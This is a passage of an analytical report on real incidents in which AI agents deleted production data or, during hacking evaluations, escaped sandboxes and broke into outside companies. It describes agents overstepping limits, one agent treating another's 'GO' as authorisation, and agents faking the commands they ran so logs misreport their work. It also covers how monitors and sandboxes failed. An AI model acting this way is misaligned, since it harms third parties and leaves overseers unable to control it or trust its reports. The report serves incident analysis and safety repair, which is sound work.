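Neither account explains how an agent working in the test environment came to use the identifier of a production volume. When Crane asked, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. Like the Replit agent's confession, this reply is weak evidence of what happened, though it fits the circumstances. The agent also quoted a rule from its instructions never to run destructive commands in git, the program that tracks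 versions of code, unless asked. Crane treats the rule as a safeguard that failed. Read literally, it doesn't cover a request to a hosting company, and such gaps are a common weakness of steering agents by written rules.

### Why the backups disappeared, and how the data came back

Crane blames the loss of the backups on where Railway kept them. He quotes its documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and argues that a copy deleted along with the original is not a backup. Abdelwahab, by contrast, says the request triggered a cascading delete, in which Railway's system removed the records that depended on the volume's record, and that this made the backups "look unavailable" to the customer. He adds that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, whether or not customers have set up their own. He doesn't specify which copy Railway eventually used, so it is unclear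 whether the customer's own backups still existed.

For PocketOS, the practical effect was the same at first. The newest backup Crane could reach was three months old. He restored it and spent the Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails as their customers arrived to collect cars. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete, and Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS has all its data back. Retellings that rely only on Crane's original post therefore overstate the permanent loss.

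### What Railway changed

Railway already gave anyone who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo the deletion. An earlier engineering post by Abdelwahab includes simplified code for this process, with the comment "Default to delayed deletion". But the command the agent used bypassed this process and deleted the volume immediately. In sungkhum's support thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, Railway confirms that it has since given that command the same 48-hour grace period. Railway also now delays the deletion of the backups.

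Both changes help with recovery. Railway still accepts the request without checking whether the volume belongs to production or whether a service is using it. Crane noticed the deletion within minutes and could have undone it the same afternoon if the delay had been in place in April. A customer away for a long weekend might not notice in time. Abdelwahab writes that "this issue can't happen moving forward", which is fair for deleting volumes, but the delay would not help if an agent with a database password emptied the tables one by one.

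On tokens, Railway promised only to review how it presents the choices. The rest of Abdelwahab's post recommends products that Railway already offered, including its own agent, which holds destructive changes for the user to review, and a connection for outside agents that uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. He claims that with the fixed tools "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". This is too strong, because a coding agent that can also read files and run shell commands can bypass the connection and use any token it finds on the disk, which is how the PocketOS agent gained access.

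Crane had asked for more than this. He wanted a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message, tokens limited to specific operations, backups stored apart from the data, and published recovery times. He also wanted the enforcement to be in the hosting company's systems, not "in a paragraph of text the model is supposed to read and obey". Railway's repair meets that last demand, since the delay applies whatever the model does, but it doesn't add the confirmation step.

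PocketOS's agent made a bad decision, applied it to the wrong volume and had far more authority than its task required. All three problems fall outside the narrow boundary. The adopted fixes provide for recovery but add no verification.

### Who could have stopped the commands

A precondition check would have needed information from outside the commands to establish what each one was about to delete. `terraform destroy` has no named target, and the Railway request identified the volume only by an ID beginning `3d2c42fb`.

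Grigorev knew that only resources from that evening should be deleted, so he could have written a script to get the list of what `destroy` would remove from Terraform and stop if the course database was on it. He could also have kept development and production in separate AWS accounts, which in his view would have made the deletion technically impossible. Crane had fewer options because he didn't know what his token could do. Keeping it out of files that the agent could read would have worked, but people rarely take that precaution with a token they believe can only change web addresses.

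The companies that make the agents are well placed to hold a command until the user approves or rejects it. Claude Code can do this, but Grigorev had turned the approval step off. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation on guardrails that "can stop shell executions or tool calls" that would destroy a production environment, but evidently none did. He doesn't say which approval settings he was using. Approval would have helped only if the user had understood what the command targeted. If a dialog had shown Crane the raw request, he would have had to recognise a volume by its identifier.

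Wang and colleagues, who label the DataTalks.Club deletion a "wrong target" case in their replication study, found that no agent caused harm in any test where a simulated user had to confirm its actions. But the simulated user approved only what the task had asked for, while real users can allow the wrong action, as Grigorev did. They also recreated the case of `terraform destroy` with an old state file and ran it three times each in Codex and Claude Code, with approval prompts off. Neither product did any damage. This may mean newer agents check more carefully before they destroy things, but three sessions per product are too few to rule out even a fairly high failure rate.

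Hosting companies have the most useful information at the moment of deletion. Railway's systems record which environment a volume belongs to and which service is using it, and a check there would apply equally to Cursor, Claude Code and a human engineer. The drawback is that customers' automated deployment scripts use the same API and, as Abdelwahab explains, rely on it to carry out valid requests immediately. These scripts can't answer a text message asking for confirmation, which is presumably why Railway chose a delay instead. A rule that asked for confirmation only when a live service was using the volume wouldn't interrupt most scripts, and it would have stopped the PocketOS deletion before any customer lost access. AWS's deletion protection already offered a similar check, but Grigorev had to turn it on.

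In practice, whoever felt responsible made the repairs. Grigorev called the incident his own fault and made all the repairs at DataTalks.Club, while Railway made the documented repairs after PocketOS. In late April, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the PocketOS deletion, and neither Grigorev nor Crane reports any change to the agent he was using. Railway's delay now covers all its customers, whereas Grigorev's safeguards protect only his own projects. Similar reports continued later in 2026. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes how Claude Opus 5 wiped 22 tables by passing a live database to Prisma as a disposable one. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* relays a developer's since-deleted claim that Claude Code removed 48,218 files from a live project in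 103 seconds.

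## The Amazon Kiro outage and a deleted Swedish television season: disputed blame

Crane and Railway disagreed about tokens and backups, but both accepted that an agent had sent the request that deleted the database. In two other cases, the agent's role is disputed. Amazon attributes an outage in December 2025 to an engineer's mistake, while some of its employees attribute it to Kiro, the company's coding agent. In October 2026, a Swedish newspaper reported that an agent had deleted a season of a reality show, but the broadcaster blamed human error.

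### The Cost Explorer outage

The Financial Times' *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (2026) relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of their account, engineers let Kiro change a system that customers use, and Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours.

An environment here is the set of servers, databases and settings that a service runs on. Engineers often delete and rebuild a test environment to clear a fault, but doing this in production leaves customers without the service until the rebuild finishes. The public accounts don't list what this environment contained or explain why restoring it took so long.

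According to TechTarget, the newspaper published its story late on 19 February 2026 and Amazon responded the next day. Amazon confirmed that a disruption hit Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of its 39 regions. It called the disruption brief, without giving a duration, and said no customer had contacted it about the problem. It attributed the disruption to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role. A role in AWS is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on, and this one evidently allowed more than it should have. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence".

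The two accounts overlap more than the headlines suggest. In its reply, Amazon disputes the cause and scale of the outage but doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment. Apart from its title, the reply mentions neither Kiro nor a deletion. The press account also includes a problem with permissions. Gizmodo reports that Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but in this case was working with an engineer who had broader permissions. So the two sides could agree on every step, from the broad permissions to the deletion, and still disagree about which step to call the cause.

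Amazon and some of its employees disagree about the facts of a second incident. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI coding tools, had been involved in an earlier outage. One senior employee described both outages as "small but entirely foreseeable", because engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening. Amazon says the claim that a second event "impacted AWS" is entirely false. Read literally, this denial does not rule out an incident that never reached AWS's customers, but neither side has published anything that would settle the question.

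Both sides also have an interest in where the blame falls. Amazon sells Kiro, so a finding that the agent had chosen badly would count against its own product. The Financial Times reported that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and that some employees were still sceptical of the tools. Employees who resent such a target might be quick to blame the agent, but that is no reason to doubt the details they gave, most of which Amazon has not disputed.

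### What "user error" implies

The outage required both the permission to delete and a decision to use it. Removing either would have prevented the outage, so "user error" and "model error" can both describe it correctly. Amazon mainly argues that a misconfigured role could cause the same trouble with any developer tool, "AI powered or not", or with a manual action. This is true, since an engineer with that role could have typed the deletion by hand. But if Kiro had chosen a smaller repair, the role might have stayed misconfigured for months without anyone noticing.

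The label matters because people tend to fix what they have named as the cause. A company that blames user error narrows the role's permissions or requires a colleague to approve the change. If it blames the model, it uses training and prompts to try to make the model prefer small repairs or ask before it deletes anything.

A good practical reason for Amazon's choice is that engineers can inspect a role and know what it allows, but nobody can be sure what a model will do next time. Replit's separate databases have the same advantage.

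A fix based on the "user error" diagnosis protects only Amazon. Amazon both makes and uses Kiro, and a new review rule for its own engineers does nothing for other companies that run Kiro with their own roles. If Kiro tends to delete environments when a smaller change would do, those customers need a change to the product. Amazon announced no such change in its reply, which is consistent with its view that the AI was not at fault. Railway's delayed deletion, by contrast, covers all its customers.

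But "model error" might be just as wrong. The engineer may have asked Kiro to rebuild the environment, or everything Kiro could read may have suggested that the environment was a test system. In either case, the decision would have been reasonable given the information available, and retraining the model would have been the wrong fix. An unnamed employee's summary of what Kiro "determined" doesn't show whether the decision was reckless or misinformed.

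A similar dispute followed a few weeks later over other incidents at Amazon. Fortune (2026) describes internal documents, seen by CNBC and the Financial Times, that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". CNBC reported that the reference to AI had disappeared from the document before the meeting it was written for. Amazon said publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it. The company said its systems had let an engineering team's mistake spread further than it should have. This explanation is more useful than "user error" alone because Amazon admits in it that the surrounding systems should have contained the mistake. The deleted phrase may have been an error that Amazon corrected, but anyone who later classified these incidents from the final document would find no AI involvement to record.

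### The lost season of *The Challenge Sverige*

On the morning of 14 October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition due to start on 22 November, had been lost. Its unnamed sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to the server that held the edited episodes, and that the agent had permanently deleted the whole project. A headline in Örn's *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (2026) stated the claim as fact, although the article attributes it to the sources. TV4, which had commissioned the show, confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and said it knew nothing about an AI. Within ten minutes, Ålandstidningen published a news-agency version, *Tekniskt haveri* (2026), whose headline mentioned the breakdown but not AI.

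TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, responded the same day. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) quotes her, in machine translation, as saying that this was not an "AI agent that acted independently". She blamed the "human factor" and said the big problem was that Mastiff's backup had not worked. The raw footage survived, so the editors could cut the season again, but the premiere moved to 2027.

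Landymore fairly points out that Lindqvist's first statement does not rule out AI. Lindqvist also said that most production companies now use AI in their work. Suppose that, much as in Grigorev's case, an editor asked an AI assistant to tidy a folder and then approved a deletion without reading the list of files. That would be human error, and the assistant would not have acted independently, but the newspaper's sources could also truthfully say that an agent had deleted the season.

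TV4 later investigated and found that human error caused the deletion and that no AI was involved, according to Priestley (2026) in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. C21Media's *TV4 blames human error rather than rogue AI for Challenge Sweden delay* also reports the broadcaster's denial.

Many headlines still said that the agent had deleted the season. On 15 October, the rest of the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* said the agent had wiped the season, but the article reported TV4's finding that it had not. Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*, mentioned human error in the subheading but told the story of the agent in the text. A day later, Utley (2026), in *An Entire Season Of The Challenge Reportedly Got Deleted By AI*, still led with the original claim.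 Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) had presented the matter as disputed on the first afternoon, so a more careful headline was possible from the start.

TV4's version is more likely. A named executive vouched for it after some kind of investigation, whereas nobody has publicly identified the agent, its task or the person who gave it access. Unlike Amazon, TV4 has no AI product to protect. Anyone who had deleted a year's work by accident would also have a motive to blame a rogue agent. Some doubt remains because the server was Mastiff's, so TV4 presumably depended on Mastiff for its evidence.

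### Evidence that would decide the two cases

Three kinds of record would answer most of the open questions.

| Record | The AWS outage | The television season |
|---|---|---|
| Session log | Whether Kiro or the engineer proposed the deletion, and whether anyone approved it | Whether an agent was running at all, and which commands it issued |
| Permission settings | What the role allowed, who had set it up, and whether it let Kiro skip the usual approval | Which accounts could delete finished episodes, and whether an agent could use one |
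| Prompts | What the engineer asked for, and whether Kiro could tell that the environment was live | What, if anything, somebody asked an agent to do with the files |

None of these records is public for either case. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that AWS wrote an internal report on the outage but did not share it. In its reply, Amazon praises its "Correction of Error" process, in which staff review such incidents together, but includes no log, prompt or permission setting. TV4 has announced the conclusion of its investigation but has not released the findings behind it, and Mastiff appears not to have published its own account.

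In the Swedish case, a file server can record which account deleted what, but this may not show whether a person or an agent did it, because an agent often works through the account of the person who started it. If an editor had launched an agent on Mastiff's server, the server's log might show only the editor's name, and an investigator could conclude in good faith that a person had deleted the files. Ruling out that mistake would require the agent's own session log or proof that no such session took place. The same problem affects Amazon's phrase "user error", because the role that Kiro used belonged to an engineer, according to the press account.

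### Coding the repairs under each account

Amazon says it "implemented numerous safeguards", but its reply describes only one, "mandatory peer review for production access". The Financial Times reports a second, staff training. As The Stack also noticed, Amazon doesn't make clear whether the peer review applies to an agent's access. It is also unclear whether a colleague reviews each change to production or only the decision to grant access.

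| Repair | Kind of fix | If the permissions were the cause | If Kiro's decision was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague reviews each change | Verification (approval) | A wide role no longer lets one engineer act alone | The colleague can reject the deletion |
| A colleague reviews each grant of access | Restriction | Fewer people and tools hold wide roles | Kiro reaches production less often, but can still delete unchecked when it does |
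| Staff training | None of the eight | Engineers may set up roles more carefully | Engineers may supervise Kiro more closely, but its decisions don't change |

The scheme classifies a repair by what it does, so the kind of fix is the same whichever account is right, but how much of the problem it covers depends on the account. Peer review of each change would work under both accounts, provided that the reviewer reads the change and understands what it will delete. Reviewing access alone would address much of the problem Amazon describes but little of the one the employees describe. If Kiro's changes already needed two approvals in normal use, as Gizmodo reports, the new rule may mainly have closed an exception.

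Where the failure arose depends more on the label. In Amazon's account, the failure was excessive authority, which falls inside the wide boundary. The employees' account adds a bad decision by the model, which came before either boundary. The harness did not misread a tool call in either account, so there is no evidence of a failure at the narrow boundary. The outage is therefore best coded as excessive authority, with a possible bad decision by the model. The fix counts as verification if Amazon's reviewers see each change.

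Whether the loss of *The Challenge Sverige* counts as an agent failure depends on whose account is correct. If Aftonbladet's sources were right, an agent had the authority to delete finished work, and removing that authority would be a restriction. If TV4 is right, the case is not an agent failure, and the equivalent restriction would apply to the staff. Under either account, a tested backup would have saved the season and would count as recovery. Neither TV4 nor Mastiff has announced any lasting repair, so there is no adopted fix to classify.

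## What AI laboratories publish about their own agents' failures

Neither Amazon nor TV4 released the logs that could have settled their disputes. The laboratories that build AI models hold the logs of their own tests, including the reasoning a model writes out before each action. Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed accounts of failures in their own systems. Some explain why a product's answers got worse, and others explain how agents under test broke into real companies' computers.

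### Why Claude's answers got worse

In August 2025, users began to complain about the answers from Claude, Anthropic's model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the complaints to the software that runs the model.

The first fault was in Anthropic's routing software. From 5 August, it sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for conversations of up to a million tokens. At first this affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but the share peaked at 16% on 31 August, two days after engineers changed how they spread traffic between servers. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, so some users got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

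The other two faults affected how Claude chooses words. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one of the more likely ones. On 25 August, a misconfiguration began to give high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context, so a few English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code contained obvious syntax errors. At about the same time, Anthropic deployed a rewrite of the code that picks the token. The new code used a fast approximate method to find the most likely tokens, but the method sometimes returned completely wrong results because of a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. An older workaround had been hiding the bug, and the engineers had removed that workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

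Anthropic had run benchmarks and spot checks, and had released changes to small groups first. It says Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which makes such faults hard to detect with benchmarks. The compiler bug also appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's privacy rules also limit which conversations engineers may read, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters and promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous evaluation of the live system and better debugging tools.

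Those tests targeted the servers. The next round of complaints, in spring 2026, came from faults in Claude Code's harness and settings. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again lists three causes.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude's default amount of reasoning because long pauses made the program look frozen. It made this trade-off deliberately, but reversed it on 7 April after users objected. On 16 April Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final answers. It removed the line four days later.

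The remaining cause was a bug. The harness normally keeps Claude's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. To make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour's break, Anthropic meant the harness to delete the older reasoning once, but it did so at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude became forgetful and repetitive and made odd tool choices. This resembles what compaction did to Yue's instruction, except that here the model lost its own reasons instead of the user's rule.

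The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and daily use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been left idle, and an unrelated change to the display suppressed it in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. The word limit had also passed weeks of testing. One evaluation showed a 3% drop only after engineers removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. Anthropic now promises to run such evaluations for every change to the prompt, release risky changes gradually, and have more staff use the same version as customers. It also re-ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given the related code, and the older Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic is therefore giving the reviewer access to more code, though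 one bug is slim evidence that this will catch others.

InfoQ (2026) compares Anthropic's explanation with an independent audit by a user, Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing straight away. InfoQ judges that the symptoms she reported closely fit the causes Anthropic gave, though Anthropic has not confirmed all her claims. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had documented the causes "in full". Its technical explanation is thorough but, unlike the 2025 account, does not estimate how many users each fault affected.

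These faults arose before the harness had any output to read, so they fall outside both the narrow and the wide boundary. Removing the word limit counts as steering, and most of the other repairs correct or restore code. The new tests check a release before customers get it, not an agent's actions, so they don't count as verification here.

### Claude on the open internet

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that during a security test its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Meta also reported that a model had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

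These tests measure how well a model can hack. In a typical exercise, called capture the flag, the model must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Laboratories switch off the safeguards that customers' versions have, to see what the model can do without them.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents in which Claude had entered the systems of outside organisations. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. The environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied it.

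In September, Anthropic published a longer analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The three models had responded differently to the evidence around them.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model then entered a security company's database. Early in the run, the model had written in its reasoning that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It later concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the date was 2026. After the run, Anthropic gave each tool result in isolation to separate copies of the model, which classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly identified such signs in only about 1% of its actions.

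Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It downloaded user records and deleted an account. An unreleased research model lost its target when the practice machine shut down on schedule. It tested at length whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that the network was a sealed replica, and broke into a neighbouring system. Later it recognised that a company was real and stopped.

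Anthropic found a fourth incident in August. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task, but a misconfigured harness did not carry out the command. The model tried to quit seven more times, and between those attempts it broke into an outside system. A working exit might have prevented the harm. When Anthropic re-ran the research model with an explicit way to abandon a broken task, the model did so every time within four turns of finding its target gone.

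### How Anthropic revised its explanation

In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". By September it concluded that the models were also at fault, because they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and took harmful actions to finish a narrow task. It also acknowledged that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. Readers could easily make the same mistake with the Replit and PocketOS agents' confessions.

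The stronger evidence came from resampling, in which researchers return to a point in the transcript, change what the model has just seen, and run it again. When Anthropic added signs that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model went ahead in about 45% of reruns with or without those signs. A line stating that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package as planned, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

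Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to Opus 4.7, but a notice that access was not permitted cut the share of reruns in which it touched the company's site from about 69% to 23%. A direct note from the operator cut it to zero. A better description of the surroundings would therefore have done little for this model, but a clear statement of scope might have prevented the harm.

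One of these experiments is also relevant to Lemkin's code freeze. Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the latest message, but in 40% when it was three turns old. The reminder was still in the conversation, so an agent can become less likely to follow a rule within a few steps even without compaction.

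Resampling also weakened the July account's interpretation of the research model's decision to stop as a sign that newer models behave better. In reruns from the same point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. These percentages are rough, because the edited transcripts still contain the model's earlier misbehaviour and other AI models graded most of the results. The comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the rates.

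### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a sandbox that had no direct internet access but let agents install software through an internal package service. The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a hacking test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these 198 tasks found they could leave messages for one another in the package service, and then exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied private data.

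Whether the environment was real mattered less here than it had for Mythos 5. One agent reasoned that it was attacking an outside company, which was "potentially outside intended scope", but continued. Another hesitated until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and then treated this as authorisation, although the fellow agent had no authority to give it. Other agents refused to take part.

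OpenAI had several chances to notice what its agents were doing. According to its technical report, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, which they decided not to stop. After an outage in early July, they found that agents had taken control of the package service. They rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July, before the people in charge understood what the agents had been doing.

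Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis, and that it contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. OpenAI first got in touch on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, after an alert about activity inside OpenAI, its staff found files that the agents had stored elsewhere, which contained Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of the credentials.

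Crane, too, could see what an agent had done to his company but not why. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the organisations in its first three incidents, and neither had even noticed a break-in. Without Anthropic's disclosure, there would probably be no public account of those break-ins.

### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe spending six days at OpenAI's offices, working from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

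Wijk and colleagues also explain the agents' behaviour somewhat differently from OpenAI. OpenAI emphasises that the agents were trying to cheat by looking up solutions, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked. The agents could already produce the right answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI also describes this false belief, but not as the main explanation. The difference affects the remedy, because protecting the answers better would not have helped much against agents that already had them.

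The investigators also found that agents had developed ways to make it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained successful fakes, all on a small scale. OpenAI, by contrast, writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs. Either way, investigators cannot assume that a session log is accurate when the agent had a reason to alter it, even though that log would be the best evidence in most of the cases above.

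OpenAI set limits on the investigation, which covered the agents' behaviour in June and July, mostly from 7 to 13 July. It excluded the incidents during training, OpenAI's own inquiry and its planned repairs. Outsiders have therefore not examined why staff let testing continue after the warnings, which is perhaps the most embarrassing question for the company. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The investigators state that, except where they say so, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". They also acknowledge that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced how they drafted and edited the report.

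Even so, their questions improved the record. OpenAI twice invited them back and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts, so it found its fourth incident only later, while collecting transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In September, Anthropic announced an agreement that gives METR eight weeks, with a possible extension, as well as access to transcripts from outside the incident period and permission to question staff about confidential matters.

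Anthropic has released one lightly redacted transcript from the seven runs involved and says it is withholding others to protect the affected organisations. But it volunteered that, while training Mythos 5, it had made a version that practised accepting failure on impossible tasks, then chose one without this training because staff found it more usable. The affected organisations could not have discovered this themselves, and Anthropic now calls the choice a mistake.

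### Classifying the repairs

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out most of that company's changes, and OpenAI lists its own in the technical report.

| Repair | Laboratory | Kind of fix |
|---|---|---|
| A second model blocks attempts to leave the test environment before they run, ends the task and alerts a person | Anthropic | Verification (precondition check) |
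| A monitor reads agents' reasoning and actions and alerts staff, who pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false | OpenAI | Verification (outcome check) |
| Stronger sandboxes and tighter limits on internet access | Both | Restriction |
| Testers confirm that the sandbox is sealed before each evaluation | Anthropic and its partners | Restriction |
| Testers confirm that each task can be solved | Anthropic and its partners | None of the eight |
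| Prompts state what is off limits as an instruction | Anthropic and its partners | Steering |
| Training rewards models for stopping when a task is impossible | Both | Steering |
| Clearer rules on who must respond to warnings | OpenAI | None of the eight |

Both laboratories have added verification, but how well it works depends on what the checking model reads. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions because, like the agent, it treated everything as simulated after the agent's repeated statements to that effect. When the transcript omitted the agent's reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. A different checker, which Claude Code uses to approve actions, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would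 have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That may be optimistic, since OpenAI had used hindsight to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour, and staff had already seen one alert in June and let the run continue.

Steering may have more effect than it did for Lemkin or Yue. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that its customers' harness and standing prompt made models over 100 times less likely to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. A partial replication of the incident, discussed below, also tests its causes.

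In both laboratories' tests, the model made bad decisions and had more access than the task required, so the failures fall partly within the wide boundary. Only the broken exit command in Anthropic's fourth incident might belong at the narrow boundary. It would if the harness misread the command, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the harness misread it or failed to execute it.

Some of OpenAI's fixes were also unfinished when it listed them. Under the heading "Changes made", its technical report lists a tool for halting tests company-wide, which OpenAI "is developing", and a protocol for escalating warnings, which it was still adding to its existing response plan. Isolated sandboxes and the monitoring of reasoning were further along, although OpenAI was still extending the monitoring to the rest of its work.

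## Twenty-two complete post-mortems from one personal assistant system

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) analyses 22 failures of a single personal assistant built on OpenClaw, the agent software that Yue used. Wu, an independent researcher who designed and runs the assistant, has published all 22 post-mortems and the system's code. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, chose which incidents to describe and released few of the logs.

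The assistant runs on one Mac and reaches its user through WhatsApp and Discord. It answers messages and handles about 40 scheduled jobs. Some collect new research papers, and others look for connections among more than a thousand saved notes and send the user a digest.

By 11 June 2026, at the end of the study, Wu had 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks. A unit test checks that a small piece of code gives the expected result. A governance check tests a rule about the whole system, for example that the model never receives more than 12 tools at once. Most of these tests and checks examine code, settings and schedules rather than an agent's individual actions, so they are not verification in the sense used here. Wu's *When Your Governance System Starts Auditing Itself* lists only 692 tests and 36 checks as of 9 April, so far fewer were in place when the early failures got past them.

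The study covers failures between 9 April and 2 June that reached the live system, lasted for some time while every automated indicator showed normal operation, and have a finished post-mortem. It excludes crashes that were immediately obvious. The public issue trackers discussed in the next section also contain silent errors, but they rarely record how long an error lasted or who noticed it.

### How Wu investigates a failure

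Under Wu's protocol, an investigator may not repair anything until they have reconstructed the chain of events from the first fault to what the user noticed. They must also explain why the failure happened when it did and not earlier, and name three causes. The trigger is the event that starts the failure, such as a malformed character in a web page. The amplifier is the design flaw that lets the fault spread, and the concealer is whatever keeps people from noticing it.

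Wu argues that repairing only the trigger achieves little, because the web will always contain more malformed characters, while a system has a limited number of amplifiers and concealers. In one case, a script used a code library without importing it. Wu corrected the script, but two days later an automated tool left out the same import in eight others. Those scripts were built to continue after an error, so they skipped the new code and every test still passed.

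The ban on early repairs exists partly because Wu found that Claude, which helps build and maintain the system, matched symptoms to plausible fixes very quickly. One chain of incidents involved five successive fixes for a problem that only required copying a file.

### The five classes

| Class | Incidents | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: platform quirks | 1 | Correct code runs on a computer that behaves differently from the developer's | A script relied on a command that macOS lacks, and reported every tool as unavailable |
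| B: wrong assumptions | 4 | The live system's files or formats differ from what the code expects | A program looked for a file in three places, all wrong, and ran without its filter for five days |
| C: swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | A program discards an error or strips out its cause | A digest failed for two days with "Bad Gateway", which hid an exhausted free quota |
| D: fabrication | 4 | An error turns into plausible but false text | The invented "platform crisis" described below |
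| E: omitted steps and blind diagnostics | 8 | Somebody forgets a step, or a diagnostic tool fails and returns nothing | A new daily job never ran |

Wu sorts failures by how the error escaped notice, not where it arose, so these counts can't be converted into shares for the narrow or the wide boundary. The classes also overlap. Class A has only one full incident, but Wu lists six smaller platform faults with it, and one of those faults silenced a monitoring script for a week in a class E incident.

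Many of these failures also occur in ordinary software. For example, the daily job in class E was marked as active in the system's list, but nobody had added it to the Mac's schedule. The job missed two evening runs before the user noticed, 48 hours later, according to Wu's (2026) post of 4 May on DEV Community, a site for programmers.

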